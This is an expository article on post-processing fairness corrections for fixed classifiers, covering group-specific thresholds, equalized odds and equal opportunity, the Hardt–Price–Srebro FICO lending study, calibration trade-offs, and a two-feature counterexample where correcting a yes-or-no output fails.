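# Post-processing fairness corrections for fixed classifiers: when they work and when they fail

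## How separate thresholds repair a fixed classifier

A classifier is a computer model that uses patterns in past records to sort people into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Such models often make more mistakes about one group than about another. Post-processing fairness corrections address this after training by leaving the model as it is and changing how the institution turns its outputs into decisions. The best-known correction sets a separate cut-off for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave a general method for finding those cut-offs, and Fairlearn, an open-source library, provides it for use with a trained classifier.

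### Why the model stays as it is

Many institutions can't train a better model because they don't own the one they use. Colleges, for instance, buy software that predicts which students will drop out, and *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that vendor contracts generally deny buyers access to the model's training procedure, parameters and architecture. The college controls the data it sends in and sees the probabilities that come back. Because it can't inspect the model, it can't foresee how changing the inputs would change the predictions, so it is left with adjusting the outputs. *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities* notes that hospitals may also lack control over training, for security or privacy reasons. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, call having no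 control over the scoring system "a common case".

Teams that can retrain the classifier can instead change the training data, for example by giving more weight to records from an under-represented group, or add a fairness requirement to the training objective. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the second approach as potentially the most accurate but requiring access to the raw data and training pipeline. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, which deals with medication for opioid addiction, recommends reweighting the data or constraining the training for teams that can retrain, and adjusting thresholds for those whose model came from a vendor.

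To fit a post-processing correction, an institution needs only a sample of people whose score, group and eventual outcome it knows. Applying the correction requires only each new person's score and group. But an institution that does not record race or sex cannot apply a threshold that depends on it.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of parity

The base model, the trained classifier that stays unchanged, gives each person a score between 0 and 1, which users normally read as the probability of the outcome, such as repaying a loan. A lender turns these scores into decisions by setting a threshold, accepting everyone above it and refusing everyone below. The best threshold depends on how much mistakes cost. In Wattenberg and colleagues' illustration, a repaid loan earns the bank $300 and a default costs it $700, so lending breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.7.

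Lowering the threshold brings in more of the people who would repay and also more of those who would not. The true positive rate is the share of eventual repayers whom the lender accepts. The false positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom the lender accepts. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the score's ROC curve. (In lending the "positive" outcome is the good one. In criminal justice it is usually rearrest, so a false positive there harms the person it concerns.)

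Write Y = 1 if a person has the outcome, D = 1 if the decision is positive, and G for the person's group. The criteria that post-processing usually aims at are then, for any two groups a and b:

- Demographic parity, where every group gets positive decisions at the same rate: P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b).
- Equal opportunity, where every group has the same true positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
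- Equalized odds, where every group has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0.

Demographic parity does not depend on who would repay. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another, so long as it approves the same percentage of each. They also note that it rules out a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. Equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit a perfect predictor, but they treat the recorded outcome as a measure of merit. *Classification* argues that equal error rates do no good when they are measured against a record that reflects past injustice. Supporters of demographic parity can also argue that every group has an equal claim to what is being allocated, regardless of predicted outcomes.

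A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, P(Y = 1 | G = g). A score is calibrated within groups if, among people in any group who receive score s, a share s has the outcome, that is, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. If 100 applicants in one group score 0.6, about 60 of them should repay. Bayes optimality is a stronger condition than calibration within groups. The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of the outcome given everything the model is allowed to see about the person, including the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that post-processing this score performs no worse than retraining.

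Bayes optimality and calibration are easy to confuse. Every Bayes-optimal score is calibrated, but a calibrated score can be nearly useless. If every member of a group is given the group's base rate as a score, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish one member from another. Calibration is also easy to achieve. *Classification* describes a standard model trained on US census data to predict income, with no fairness step, whose scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups. A vendor's assurance that its scores are calibrated is therefore weak evidence that separate thresholds will produce good decisions.

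### A worked example with two groups of loan applicants

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, with calibrated scores.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

Multiplying each score by the number of people who have it and adding the results gives 62 expected repayers in group A and 44 in group B, so the base rates are 62% and 44%.

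With a common threshold of 0.6, the lender accepts 60 people from A, of whom 48 are expected to repay, and 30 from B, of whom 23 are expected to repay. The true positive rates are 48/62 (77%) for A and 23/44 (52%) for B. A creditworthy applicant from B is therefore much less likely to get a loan than one from A, even though the scores are calibrated and the lender treats equal scores equally. This happens because B's repayers tend to have lower scores.

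If the lender lowers B's threshold to 0.4 and leaves A's unchanged, it also accepts the 20 people in B with a score of 0.5, of whom 10 are expected to repay. B's true positive rate rises to 33/44, or 75%. Expected errors in B, counting both defaulters accepted and repayers refused, stay at 28, because accepting a person with score s adds an error with probability 1 − s and removes one with probability s. The expected net change is 1 − 2s, which is zero when s is 0.5.

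Demographic parity causes more errors. The lender must accept 60 people from B, so it has to draw the next ten by lot from the 30 applicants who share a score of 0.3. Each adds 0.4 expected errors, raising the total from 28 to 32.

| Rule | Accepted | True positive rate | False positive rate | Expected errors | Accepted who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, threshold 0.6 | 60 | 77% | 32% | 26 | 80% |
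| Group B, threshold 0.6 | 30 | 52% | 13% | 28 | 77% |
| Group B, threshold 0.4 | 50 | 75% | 30% | 28 | 66% |
| Group B, threshold 0.4, plus 10 by lot at score 0.3 | 60 | 82% | 43% | 32 | 60% |

Closing the last two points of the gap in true positive rates also requires a lottery that gives each person with a score of 0.3 about a 12% chance of a loan. Fairlearn's tool routinely randomizes decisions in this way. In its demonstration on hospital readmissions, it marks a woman as a likely readmission if her score is above 0.110, and with probability 0.37 if her score is between 0.096 and 0.110.

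Equalized odds is stricter because the false positive rates must match too. In this example, the way to meet it that adds the fewest expected errors is to keep B's threshold at 0.4 and refuse about two of A's 60 successful applicants, chosen by lottery among those with A's top two scores. This lowers A's true and false positive rates to B's 75% and 30%, and raises A's expected errors from 26 to 27. Fairlearn's guide warns about this kind of result, which makes the better-off group worse off without helping the other and which philosophers call "leveling down".

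The trade-off in the example holds more generally. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the decision to detain or release defendants before trial. They proved that the rule with the highest utility applies a single threshold to everyone's true risk. If the rule must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best rule uses a separate threshold for each group. The two rules generally differ, so imposing either constraint generally lowers utility. Their proof assumes that risk varies continuously, so that some threshold always meets the target exactly. The example above needs lotteries because its scores take only five values.

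Separate thresholds also draw the legal and moral objection that they hold people to different standards because of their group. Fairlearn's guide notes that they might count as disparate treatment in American law or direct discrimination in European law. Corbett-Davies and colleagues observe that a common threshold satisfies one important idea of equality, a single standard for all. The objection is strongest when the score means the same thing in every group, as it does here, and weaker when it doesn't. Wattenberg and colleagues simulate two groups that are equally likely to repay loans but have different score distributions, so a common threshold gives one group fewer loans for no good reason. When a score is miscalibrated, different thresholds on it can amount to the same threshold on actual risk.

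### Random flipping and the reject option

Group-specific thresholds accept each person whose score clears the cut-off for their group, with a lottery for people at the cut-off if necessary. Random flipping reverses a set share of each group's yes or no decisions at random, so it can be used when the base model outputs only decisions. The reject option relabels people close to the decision boundary, accepting those in the disadvantaged group and rejecting those in the favoured one.

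For two groups, flipping is defined by four probabilities: in each group, the probability that a yes stays a yes and the probability that a no becomes a yes. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best four is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that is easy to solve. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) developed a related method that preserves calibration. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the group the model serves better with that group's base rate, until one chosen error measure is equal across groups. They were not happy with the result, writing that most practitioners would object to withholding predictions at random in health care or criminal justice.

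Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, describe a decision-maker who scores each person's merit and then adds or subtracts something for the person's group. This changes the decision only for people near the boundary, so the reject option revises only those decisions. In the loan example, a narrow band containing only the score 0.5 would accept B's 20 people there and refuse A's, the same outcome as thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the lender widens the band to include 0.3 and 0.7, it accepts 30 people from A and 80 from B. The band's width is the only control, and changing it moves both groups' thresholds at once.

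A ten-person example in the online guide *Post-processing Algorithms* overshoots in the same way. The number of citizens accepted falls from six of six to four of six, the number of non-citizens accepted rises from one of four to three of four, and wrong decisions rise from one to three. The reject option can also fail on real data. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues tried to correct models for asthma and hospital readmission. Their criteria were subgroup gaps under five percentage points and limits on lost accuracy and on changes in the number of alerts. Adjusted thresholds met these criteria, but the reject option did not.

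### Why the criteria conflict

In 2016 ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had labelled black defendants risky more than twice as often as white ones. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings were correct, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a choice between them is almost unavoidable. A score can be calibrated within each group while giving both groups' positives the same average score, and both groups' negatives the same average score, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting these conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect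 prediction.

Pleiss and colleagues give a short proof. In a group with base rate μ, let f be the average score of members who lack the outcome, and m the average shortfall from 1 among those who have it. If the score is calibrated, its average over the group must equal μ, so μ(1 − m) + (1 − μ)f = μ, which simplifies to m = f(1 − μ)/μ. On a graph of m against f, this is a straight line through the origin whose slope depends only on the base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where the model makes no errors. In the loan example, the average score of repayers is 0.73 in group A and 0.59 in group B, although the score is perfectly calibrated in both.

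Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ between groups. A group's acceptance rate is its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times its false positive rate. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, as equalized odds requires, their acceptance rates can match only when those two rates equal each other, which would make the lender's decisions no better than random selection. In the equalized-odds solution above, the lender accepts 58% of A and 50% of B.

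Despite these theorems, the lender can keep a calibrated score and still make decisions that satisfy equalized odds, because calibration applies to the score and equalized odds to the decisions. But accepted applicants in the two groups then repay at different rates. With thresholds of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, 80% of the accepted applicants in A repay but only 66% of those in B, and a careless reader of the loan records may conclude that B's borrowers are worse risks than A's at the same score. The theorems also take people's behaviour as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models behaviour as responding to the decision rule, and finds that changing the stakes of the classification can reconcile equal error rates with positive decisions that are equally predictive for each group. A lender who can adjust only thresholds cannot change the stakes, and must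 choose between the two criteria.

### Poor decisions and lost parity

Suppose the model has no information about B's applicants except their base rate, and scores every one of them 0.44. The score is still calibrated, and the lender can still reach demographic parity by accepting 60 of the 100 by lot, but expected errors in B rise from 32 with the informative score to 51. The lender can also reach equal opportunity by accepting 77% of B by lot, with 53 expected errors. An auditor who looked only at the parity measure would pass the lender with either score. If B were a small part of the population, the model's overall accuracy could stay high despite the added errors.

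Parity can also fail when the score is informative, because the lender fits thresholds on one set of people and applies them to another. The first set may be too small. With 44 repayers in B, the measured true positive rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so a threshold that closes the gap in the sample can leave a wide one outside it. The set may also be unrepresentative, since a lender normally learns who repays only from people who got a loan. Or the population may change afterwards (distribution shift). Suppose ten of B's applicants drop from a score of 0.7 to 0.3, and ten more from 0.5 to 0.1, with every score still calibrated and the threshold still at 0.4. B's true positive rate falls from 75% to 58%, while A's stays at 77%.

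## Credit scores: the method and its guarantee

Hardt and colleagues demonstrated their correction on American credit scores. A credit score is a typical example of a base model that its users cannot change. FICO, the company behind the best-known scores, keeps its formula private, and a lender decides only the minimum score to require.

### The lending data

The study used 301,536 FICO-based scores from the credit agency TransUnion, which the Federal Reserve had gathered in 2003 for a report to Congress. The scores covered four groups: Asian, black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white. Responsibly's *Demo*, part of the documentation for a Python fairness library, explains that the Social Security Administration supplied people's self-reported race. The public dataset contains only summaries for each score and group, not individual records. For each group, Hardt and colleagues needed only its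 size, the share of its members below each score, and the share at each score who avoided default. An institution can therefore fit thresholds from aggregate tables.

Hardt and colleagues counted a person as a defaulter if they went at least 90 days without paying a debt, on at least one account, in the following 18 to 24 months. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans, 18% of people default on some account, but only about 2% default on a given new loan. They chose the broader definition because a higher default rate makes the differences between fairness criteria easier to see. They also assumed that lending breaks even at 620, so each defaulter costs the lender about 4.6 times (82/18) what a borrower who doesn't default brings in. Their profit figures illustrate how the criteria compare and are not estimates for a real lender.

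The four groups had very different scores. On the Federal Reserve's converted scale of 0 to 100, 7.9% of black people scored 2 or below, compared with 1.8% of white people, according to Responsibly. Default rates at the same score also differed somewhat between groups. At a score of 2, 6.4% of Asian people avoided default, compared with 2.1% of black people. At a score of 98, the figure was between 98.2% and 99.2% in every group.

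*Exercise Class 7* (Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025) provides simulated data modelled on the FICO study, with non-default rates above and below a score of 620 for each group. Those rates imply that a single threshold of 620 for all groups accepts about 83% of Asian and 81% of white non-defaulters, but only about two thirds of Hispanic and 60% of black non-defaulters.

### From ROC curves to thresholds

The method starts with a separate ROC curve for each group, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. A threshold that nobody clears gives the bottom-left corner, and one that everybody clears gives the top-right corner. A useless score produces the diagonal between them, and a good one produces a curve that bends towards the top left. A low curve means that the score does a poor job of telling the group's defaulters from its non-defaulters.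 It doesn't mean that the group defaults often, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. In the FICO data, the score distinguished defaulters from non-defaulters best among white people.

For equal opportunity, the lender draws a horizontal line across the graph. A line at 75%, for example, meets each group's curve at the threshold that accepts 75% of that group's non-defaulters. Every height gives a different set of thresholds, and the lender wants the most profitable set. Each group's cost is a convex function of the height, so the total cost has no false minimum, and a computer can quickly find the best height by repeatedly narrowing the range. If the scores are fine-grained enough for the curves to be continuous, the lender needs no lottery.

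Equalized odds requires more, because every group must be at the same point on the graph. One threshold per group can achieve this only where all the curves meet. They may meet only at the two corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody, and any other meeting point may be a poor operating point.

Hardt and colleagues get around this by choosing at random between two thresholds for each applicant. Suppose a strict threshold accepts 50% of a group's non-defaulters and 10% of its defaulters, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 40%. A lender that chooses by tossing a fair coin will accept 70% of non-defaulters and 25% of defaulters, halfway between the two points. With other odds, it can reach any point on the straight line between them. The lender therefore accepts applicants who clear both thresholds, refuses those who clear neither, and decides at random for those in between.

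By mixing thresholds in this way, the lender can put a group anywhere between its curve and the diagonal. Equalized odds is then possible at any point under all the groups' curves. The best of these points are on the upper edge of the overlap, which follows the lowest curve at each false positive rate.

The worst-served group limits everyone under equalized odds, because a lottery can bring a group below its curve by ignoring some of the information in the score, but no treatment of the score can lift a group above its curve. Suppose the score contains no information about group B's applicants beyond their base rate. B's curve is then the diagonal, so equalized odds forces the lender to treat A's applicants as if their scores were useless too. Under that constraint, the rule with the fewest errors is to lend to everybody, which produces 94 expected errors among the 200 applicants, compared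 with 55 when the score was informative about both groups. Equal opportunity would still let the lender use A's scores.

The group with the lowest curve can change with the false positive rate. With the original loan scores, group A's curve is slightly lower at false positive rates under about 26%, and group B's is lower above that.

Classifiers that don't rely on thresholds generally need lotteries too. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove that a deterministic classifier, whatever features it uses and however it uses them, can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data, and that a randomized one can usually do so without becoming trivial.

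### What each rule cost the lender

Hardt and colleagues compared five lending rules, each of which earns as much as its constraint allows.

| Rule | Threshold | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, the score at which 82% avoid default | 100% |
| Race blind | 620 for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group, accepting the same share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
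| Equalized odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group, accepting the same share of people | 69.8% |

Within each group, the equal-opportunity threshold lies between the one that maximizes profit and the one that demographic parity requires. So does the average of the two equalized-odds thresholds. The two most profitable rules make it much harder for black non-defaulters to get loans than for other non-defaulters. Under demographic parity, black non-defaulters have the easiest time getting loans.

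Under equal opportunity, the lender lost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what it lost under demographic parity. It lost more than twice as much under equalized odds as under equal opportunity, because it could no longer use the score's better accuracy among white applicants to turn away more white defaulters. That would make it harder for white defaulters to get a loan than for defaulters from other groups, which equalized odds forbids. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious overall, so non-defaulters in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

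*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) fits equalized-odds thresholds to the same Federal Reserve data. These thresholds maximize accuracy rather than profit, so they differ from those behind the table above, but they show what the rule looks like in practice. The scores are on the 0 to 100 scale.

| Group | No loan below | Certain loan from | Chance of a loan in between |
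|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | no lottery |
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |

Hispanic applicants had the lowest curve at the chosen point, so a single threshold of 30 was enough for them. Lotteries between two thresholds brought the other three groups down to the same error rates. The average thresholds, weighted by how often each applied, were about 25 for black applicants, 30 for Hispanic, 37.5 for white and 39 for Asian. With each group at its most accurate threshold, Small and colleagues measured a gap in error rates of 0.28. After the correction, the gap was below 0.0001.

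The small gap is weak evidence of how well parity would last, because it was measured on the same data used to set the thresholds. Hardt and colleagues also assume that the lender knows the true relationship between score, group and outcome, and they ignore sampling error. Their study therefore measures only what parity costs a lender who has the right thresholds.

They regard part of the cost as a benefit because it gives the lender a reason to improve its predictions. A lender that only maximizes profit has little reason to do so for a small group, and good borrowers in that group are refused loans as a result. If the lender must accept the same share of good borrowers from every group, poor predictions lead to defaults that it has to pay for. The incentive is stronger under equalized odds, where bad predictions for even a tiny group worsen the decisions about everyone.

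When equal opportunity is applied to FICO scores, the lender bears the cost of uncertainty, although FICO builds the score. Wattenberg and colleagues describe the criterion slightly differently, as moving the "burden of uncertainty" onto the creators of the scoring system. The lender can collect more information about its applicants or look for another vendor, but it can't improve FICO's formula. FICO therefore has an incentive to improve it only to the extent that the market passes on the lender's cost.

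### Why the score and the group are enough

The shares of profit in the FICO study compare different ways of using one score, so they do not show whether a lender could have done better by training a new classifier on the applicants' full files with fairness built in. Hardt and colleagues prove that it could not have, provided the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of repayment given the applicant's file and group.

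A lender can replace any classifier that meets the fairness criterion, however complicated its use of the files, with a simpler procedure. When an applicant arrives, the lender picks a random person with the same group and score, and gives the applicant the decision the original classifier would have given that person. This procedure needs only the applicant's score and group, and it accepts the same share of people at each score in each group as the original.

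The simple procedure accepts different individuals from the complicated classifier, but with a Bayes-optimal score this does not change the expected results. Everyone in a group with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of repaying, and nothing else in their files can improve on that estimate. Whichever of them the lender accepts, 70% should repay. The simple procedure therefore has the same true positive rate, false positive rate and acceptance rate in each group as the complicated classifier, and the same expected loss. This holds for every fair classifier, including the best one.

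Suppose a classifier with access to applicants' files accepts 12 of the 30 applicants in group A with a score of 0.7. If the score is Bayes-optimal, about 8.4 of the 12 will repay, and a lottery that accepts 12 of the 30 will do equally well. But suppose the score is only calibrated, and the files show that 15 of the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 15 have a 50% chance. The average is still 70%, so the score passes a calibration check. If the classifier uses the files to accept 12 applicants from the better half, the expected number who repay is 10.8, compared with 8.4 under the lottery. Post-processing can't recover the difference because both kinds of applicant have the same score.

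The proof works for any criterion that depends only on decisions, groups and outcomes, including demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. It does not cover a requirement to treat applicants with similar files alike, because the replacement procedure does not use the files.

Tang and Zhang prove that a classifier trained under the equalized-odds constraint, with access to all the features, can always do at least as well as one corrected afterwards. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it sounds less favourable to post-processing. The two approaches perform equally well when the score is Bayes-optimal, and training can do better only when it is not.

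FICO scores are not Bayes-optimal in this sense, because in the Federal Reserve data the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups. A lender could correct this by converting scores to probabilities separately for each group, but that would not restore information that FICO never collected or that the formula lost. The 92.8% for equal opportunity is therefore a share of the best profit obtainable with FICO scores, and a better score might raise both the maximum and the share.

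### How much an imperfect score can cost

Since no real score is perfect, Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage. They measure how far a score R is from the Bayes-optimal score R* by the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d(R, R*) = the largest value, over all groups a, outcomes y and thresholds t, of |P(R > t | G = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | G = a, Y = y)|.

To compute the distance for two groups, A and B, one would divide each group into repayers and defaulters. For each of these four sets and each threshold, one would compare the share of people whose real score is above the threshold with the share whose ideal score is above it. The distance is the largest difference between these shares. If 70% of B's repayers have a real score above 0.5, 75% have an ideal score above 0.5, and no other difference is larger, the distance is 0.05.

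By the theorem, some equalized-odds classifier made from R has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d(R, R*) above that of the best possible equalized-odds classifier. The same bound holds for equal opportunity. Expected loss here is the average per person, where each mistake counts for at most 1.

The constant comes from three steps. If the distance is d, each point on an ideal ROC curve has a counterpart on the real curve at most d away horizontally and d vertically, so at most √2 × d in a straight line. The groups' counterparts may be in different places, so a single point that both groups can reach may be up to 2d from the ideal one. Converting that distance into loss multiplies it by at most √2.

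The bound allows 2.8 extra mistakes per 100 people at a distance of 0.01, which is a useful guarantee, but it allows 14 at a distance of 0.05. In the loan example, the best equalized-odds rule makes 27.5 expected mistakes per 100 applicants, and accepting everyone makes 47. Once the distance reaches 0.07, the theorem no longer guarantees that the corrected classifier will beat accepting everyone.

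The actual loss can be far below the bound. Suppose a vendor halves all the Bayes-optimal loan scores. This preserves the ranking of applicants, so every ROC curve stays the same. The lender can make the same decisions by halving its thresholds, so the extra loss is zero. But 58 of A's 62 repayers had scores above 0.45, and now none do, so the distance is at least 0.94 and the bound allows 2.6 extra mistakes per person, even though a single yes-or-no decision can produce at most one.

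A more serious limitation is that an institution can't calculate the distance, because it doesn't know the Bayes-optimal score. A calibrated score can still be far from the Bayes-optimal one. If the original loan scores were Bayes-optimal, the calibrated score of 0.44 for every member of B is at a distance of at least 0.75 from them. Having few features doesn't make a score safe either. Woodworth and colleagues later constructed an example with only two features in which the correction fails. Measuring how much post-processing loses with ordinary models takes experiments, such as a later comparison of eleven thousand models on census and medical data.

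If the lender knows how scores and outcomes are distributed in each group, the corrected classifier in the theorem satisfies equalized odds exactly, however bad the score is, but the score's faults cause extra mistakes. Hardt and colleagues caution that "near-optimal" means close to the best fair classifier, which may itself be poor and much worse than the uncorrected one. They recommend investing in better features and more data first, and correcting the outputs only when that is no longer an option.

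### Lotteries between similar applicants

Small and colleagues object to the lotteries that equalized odds requires. Under the thresholds they fitted, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

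They also consider it unfair that black applicants in the lottery range have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant ever has, and that no black applicant ever has the white applicants' 50% chance. This complaint is weaker than the first because it concerns which probabilities appear in each group's rule, not how the rule treats any particular applicant.

They replace the flat lottery with a chance that rises continuously with the score, from zero at the lower threshold to 100% at the upper one. They try several shapes for this rise and refit the thresholds for each. The simplest shape, made of two straight lines, gives the white applicant at 25 about a 19% chance and the one at 49.5 about 89%.

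On the credit data, the remedy changed accuracy in each group by less than 0.02 percentage points, and the gaps in error rates stayed around 0.0001 or less. Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on a group's base rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. Two lotteries that give the group the same true and false positive rates are equally accurate, however they distribute the chances. A lender that has to use lotteries therefore has little reason to prefer the flat kind.

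But the remedy still relies on chance, and it can expose more people to it. Hardt and colleagues chose the lottery ranges that contained the fewest people. The two-line version widens the range for white applicants from 25–50 to 9.5–52, so some people whose outcome was certain now depend on luck. It also treats people from different groups differently. At a score of 25, a black applicant's chance of a loan under the two-line version is about 84%, compared with 19% for a white applicant. Small and colleagues accept this because they define similarity only within a group. A lender that finds lotteries unacceptable can aim for equal opportunity instead, which doesn't require a lottery when scores are as fine-grained as FICO's.

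### Two situations with the same numbers

The optimality proof takes the fairness criterion as given. Hardt and colleagues themselves raise a problem with the criterion. They construct two examples to prove that the same scores, groups and outcomes can come from situations that seem morally quite different.

Both examples have two groups of equal size. In the favoured group 88% of people repay their loans, and in the other group 12% do. In the first example, the lender sees a measure of each applicant's financial record and something that reveals the applicant's group, such as the language spoken at home. Among people with the same outcome, financial records have the same distribution in both groups. The most accurate score adds one point to the record for members of the favoured group and subtracts one for everyone else. Two people with identical records of 0 then get scores of +1 and −1,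 which correspond to repayment probabilities of 88% and 12%, solely because they belong to different groups.

In the second example, the lender sees only income, and the chance of repaying depends on income alone. The favoured group tends to earn more. The most accurate score is income itself, on a scale where +1 again corresponds to an 88% chance of repaying and −1 to a 12% chance. Two people get different scores only because their incomes differ.

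Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that score, group and outcome have the same joint distribution in both examples. Any test that uses only those three must therefore give the same result for both. Equalized odds, demographic parity and calibration are all tests of this kind.

It applies to the correction as well. In both examples, equalized odds requires a threshold two points higher for the favoured group, and no lottery is needed because the two ROC curves have the same shape. In the first example, the higher threshold cancels the points that the score added and subtracted for group membership, so people with equal financial records get equal treatment. In the second, it holds people with equal incomes to different standards. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination". They think it can be reasonable because it makes the lender pay for the uncertainty in its predictions,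 but acknowledge that it is a form of affirmative action.

More data alone would not settle the matter. Even with every feature, the lender could find that the income figure equals the financial record plus or minus the point for group membership, and both explanations would still fit. The lender also has to know what the features mean and how they come to be related to repayment. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend treating a failed test as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination. A lender that built its own score can investigate, but one that bought a proprietary score may be unable to find out which features went into it.

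## A two-feature example in which the correction fails

Hardt and colleagues' guarantee covers scores that equal the true probability of the outcome. Many base models output something cruder, such as a yes or no. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the correction can fail badly for such models. Its counterexample has only two features, and the base model is the most accurate classifier possible.

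### The most accurate classifier and its correction

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 500 of them would repay. The lender knows each applicant's group G, which is 0 or 1, and one other feature X, also 0 or 1. With repayment coded as 1 and default as 0, G matches the outcome for 90% of applicants and X matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, G and X are independent. (Woodworth and colleagues let G be wrong with probability ε and X with probability 2ε, for any ε below 1/4. Here ε is 0.1.)

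| Group | X | Repayers | Defaulters | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

A lender that wants the fewest mistakes accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, which here means everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. X never changes the decision because G is more reliable, so the lender follows G whenever the two disagree. The best yes-or-no classifier therefore outputs G and is right 90% of the time. Its true and false positive rates are both 100% in group 1 and both zero in group 0, the largest possible gap.

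A correction uses only the classifier's output and the applicant's group, which are identical in this example. It can therefore only accept a random share of each group, so it accepts that group's repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires the lender to accept the same share of both groups. Because half of all applicants repay, the lender's decisions are right half the time, whatever that share is. Equal opportunity and demographic parity lead to the same result.

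Yet the lender could have accepted everyone with X = 1. That rule accepts 360 of the 450 repayers in group 1 and 40 of the 50 in group 0, which is 80% of each. It accepts 10 of the 50 defaulters in group 1 and 90 of the 450 in group 0, which is 20% of each. It therefore satisfies equalized odds exactly, and it classifies 80% of applicants correctly.

A more accurate base model does not prevent this failure. When ε is 0.01, the classifier that outputs G is right 99% of the time and the rule that uses X is right 98% of the time, but the corrected classifier is right only half the time. Woodworth and colleagues prove a similar result for hinge loss, the training objective behind support vector machines.

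### Thresholds on the full score

The problem disappears if the lender has the Bayes-optimal score, which is the probability in the last column of the table. Bayes's rule gives this score. For a member of group 1 with X = 0, for example, it is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69.

Group 1 then has scores of 0.97 and 0.69, and group 0 has scores of 0.31 and 0.03. If the lender sets a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0, it accepts exactly the people with X = 1. It doesn't need a lottery, because both groups' ROC curves have their corner at the same point, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. No rule that satisfies equalized odds makes fewer mistakes.

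Correcting the yes-or-no output lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. Any method that satisfies equalized odds in this population would lose at least 10 of those points. The other 30 were lost because the base model turned both 0.97 and 0.69 into "yes", which discarded the difference between them.

Readers can miss this difference because "Bayes-optimal" describes both the score and the classifier that outputs G. The guarantee of best performance that Tang and Zhang cite applies to the score. An institution that buys a model should therefore ask the vendor for probabilities, even if it only needs decisions.

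### When the model class discards the information

The correction can fail even when the base model outputs probabilities. Woodworth and colleagues' second example uses the same population but trains the base model with squared loss, which favors predictions close to the true probability. The model must be a linear formula, w₁X + w₂G + b, in which the absolute values of the two weights add up to at most 0.3. Developers often impose limits of this kind because an unconstrained model will fit the noise in a finite sample.

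Under this limit, any weight on X has to come out of the weight on G, and G is the better predictor. The best formula is 0.35 + 0.3G, so everyone in group 1 scores 0.65 and everyone in group 0 scores 0.35. The score again contains nothing but the group. The best fair correction is to predict 0.5 for everybody, with a squared loss of 0.25. The formula 0.35 + 0.3X is fair, stays within the limit and has a loss of 0.1825. (Woodworth and colleagues' own expression gives 0.2425, because its last term has the wrong sign.)

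Limiting the number of features causes the same problem. If the formula can use only one, the best choice is 0.1 + 0.8G, which gives everyone in one group a score of 0.9 and everyone in the other 0.1. These are the groups' base rates, so the score is calibrated but uninformative within each group.

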